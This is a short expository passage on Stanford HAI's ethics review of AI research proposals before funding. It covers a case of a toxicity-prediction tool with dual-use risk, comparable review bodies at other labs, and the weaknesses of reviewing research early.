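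One team planned a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found that the existing guidance was inadequate. When they went back to the panel for more help, the panel began developing a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. A conference would have struggled to prompt any of this in the few weeks before its decisions.

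Other institutions also review research before it starts. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) mentions an ethics programme that Microsoft Research set up in 2013 and a committee that Google DeepMind set up in 2019. Early review has its own weakness because researchers can't yet know exactly what they will build. A team that promises to release only the harmless parts of a model may find two years later that other researchers want the harmful parts.

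People who run or work on the review wrote Stanford HAI's account of it to persuade the US National Science Foundation to adopt something similar. They do not report how many proposals lost their funding or whether researchers kept their promises. Someone could compare the written promises with the results that many of the projects must have published by now. The review also has less influence once the researchers have the money, usually long before they decide what to release. A funder could keep some influence by holding back the last payment until the team shows that it released the work as agreed.
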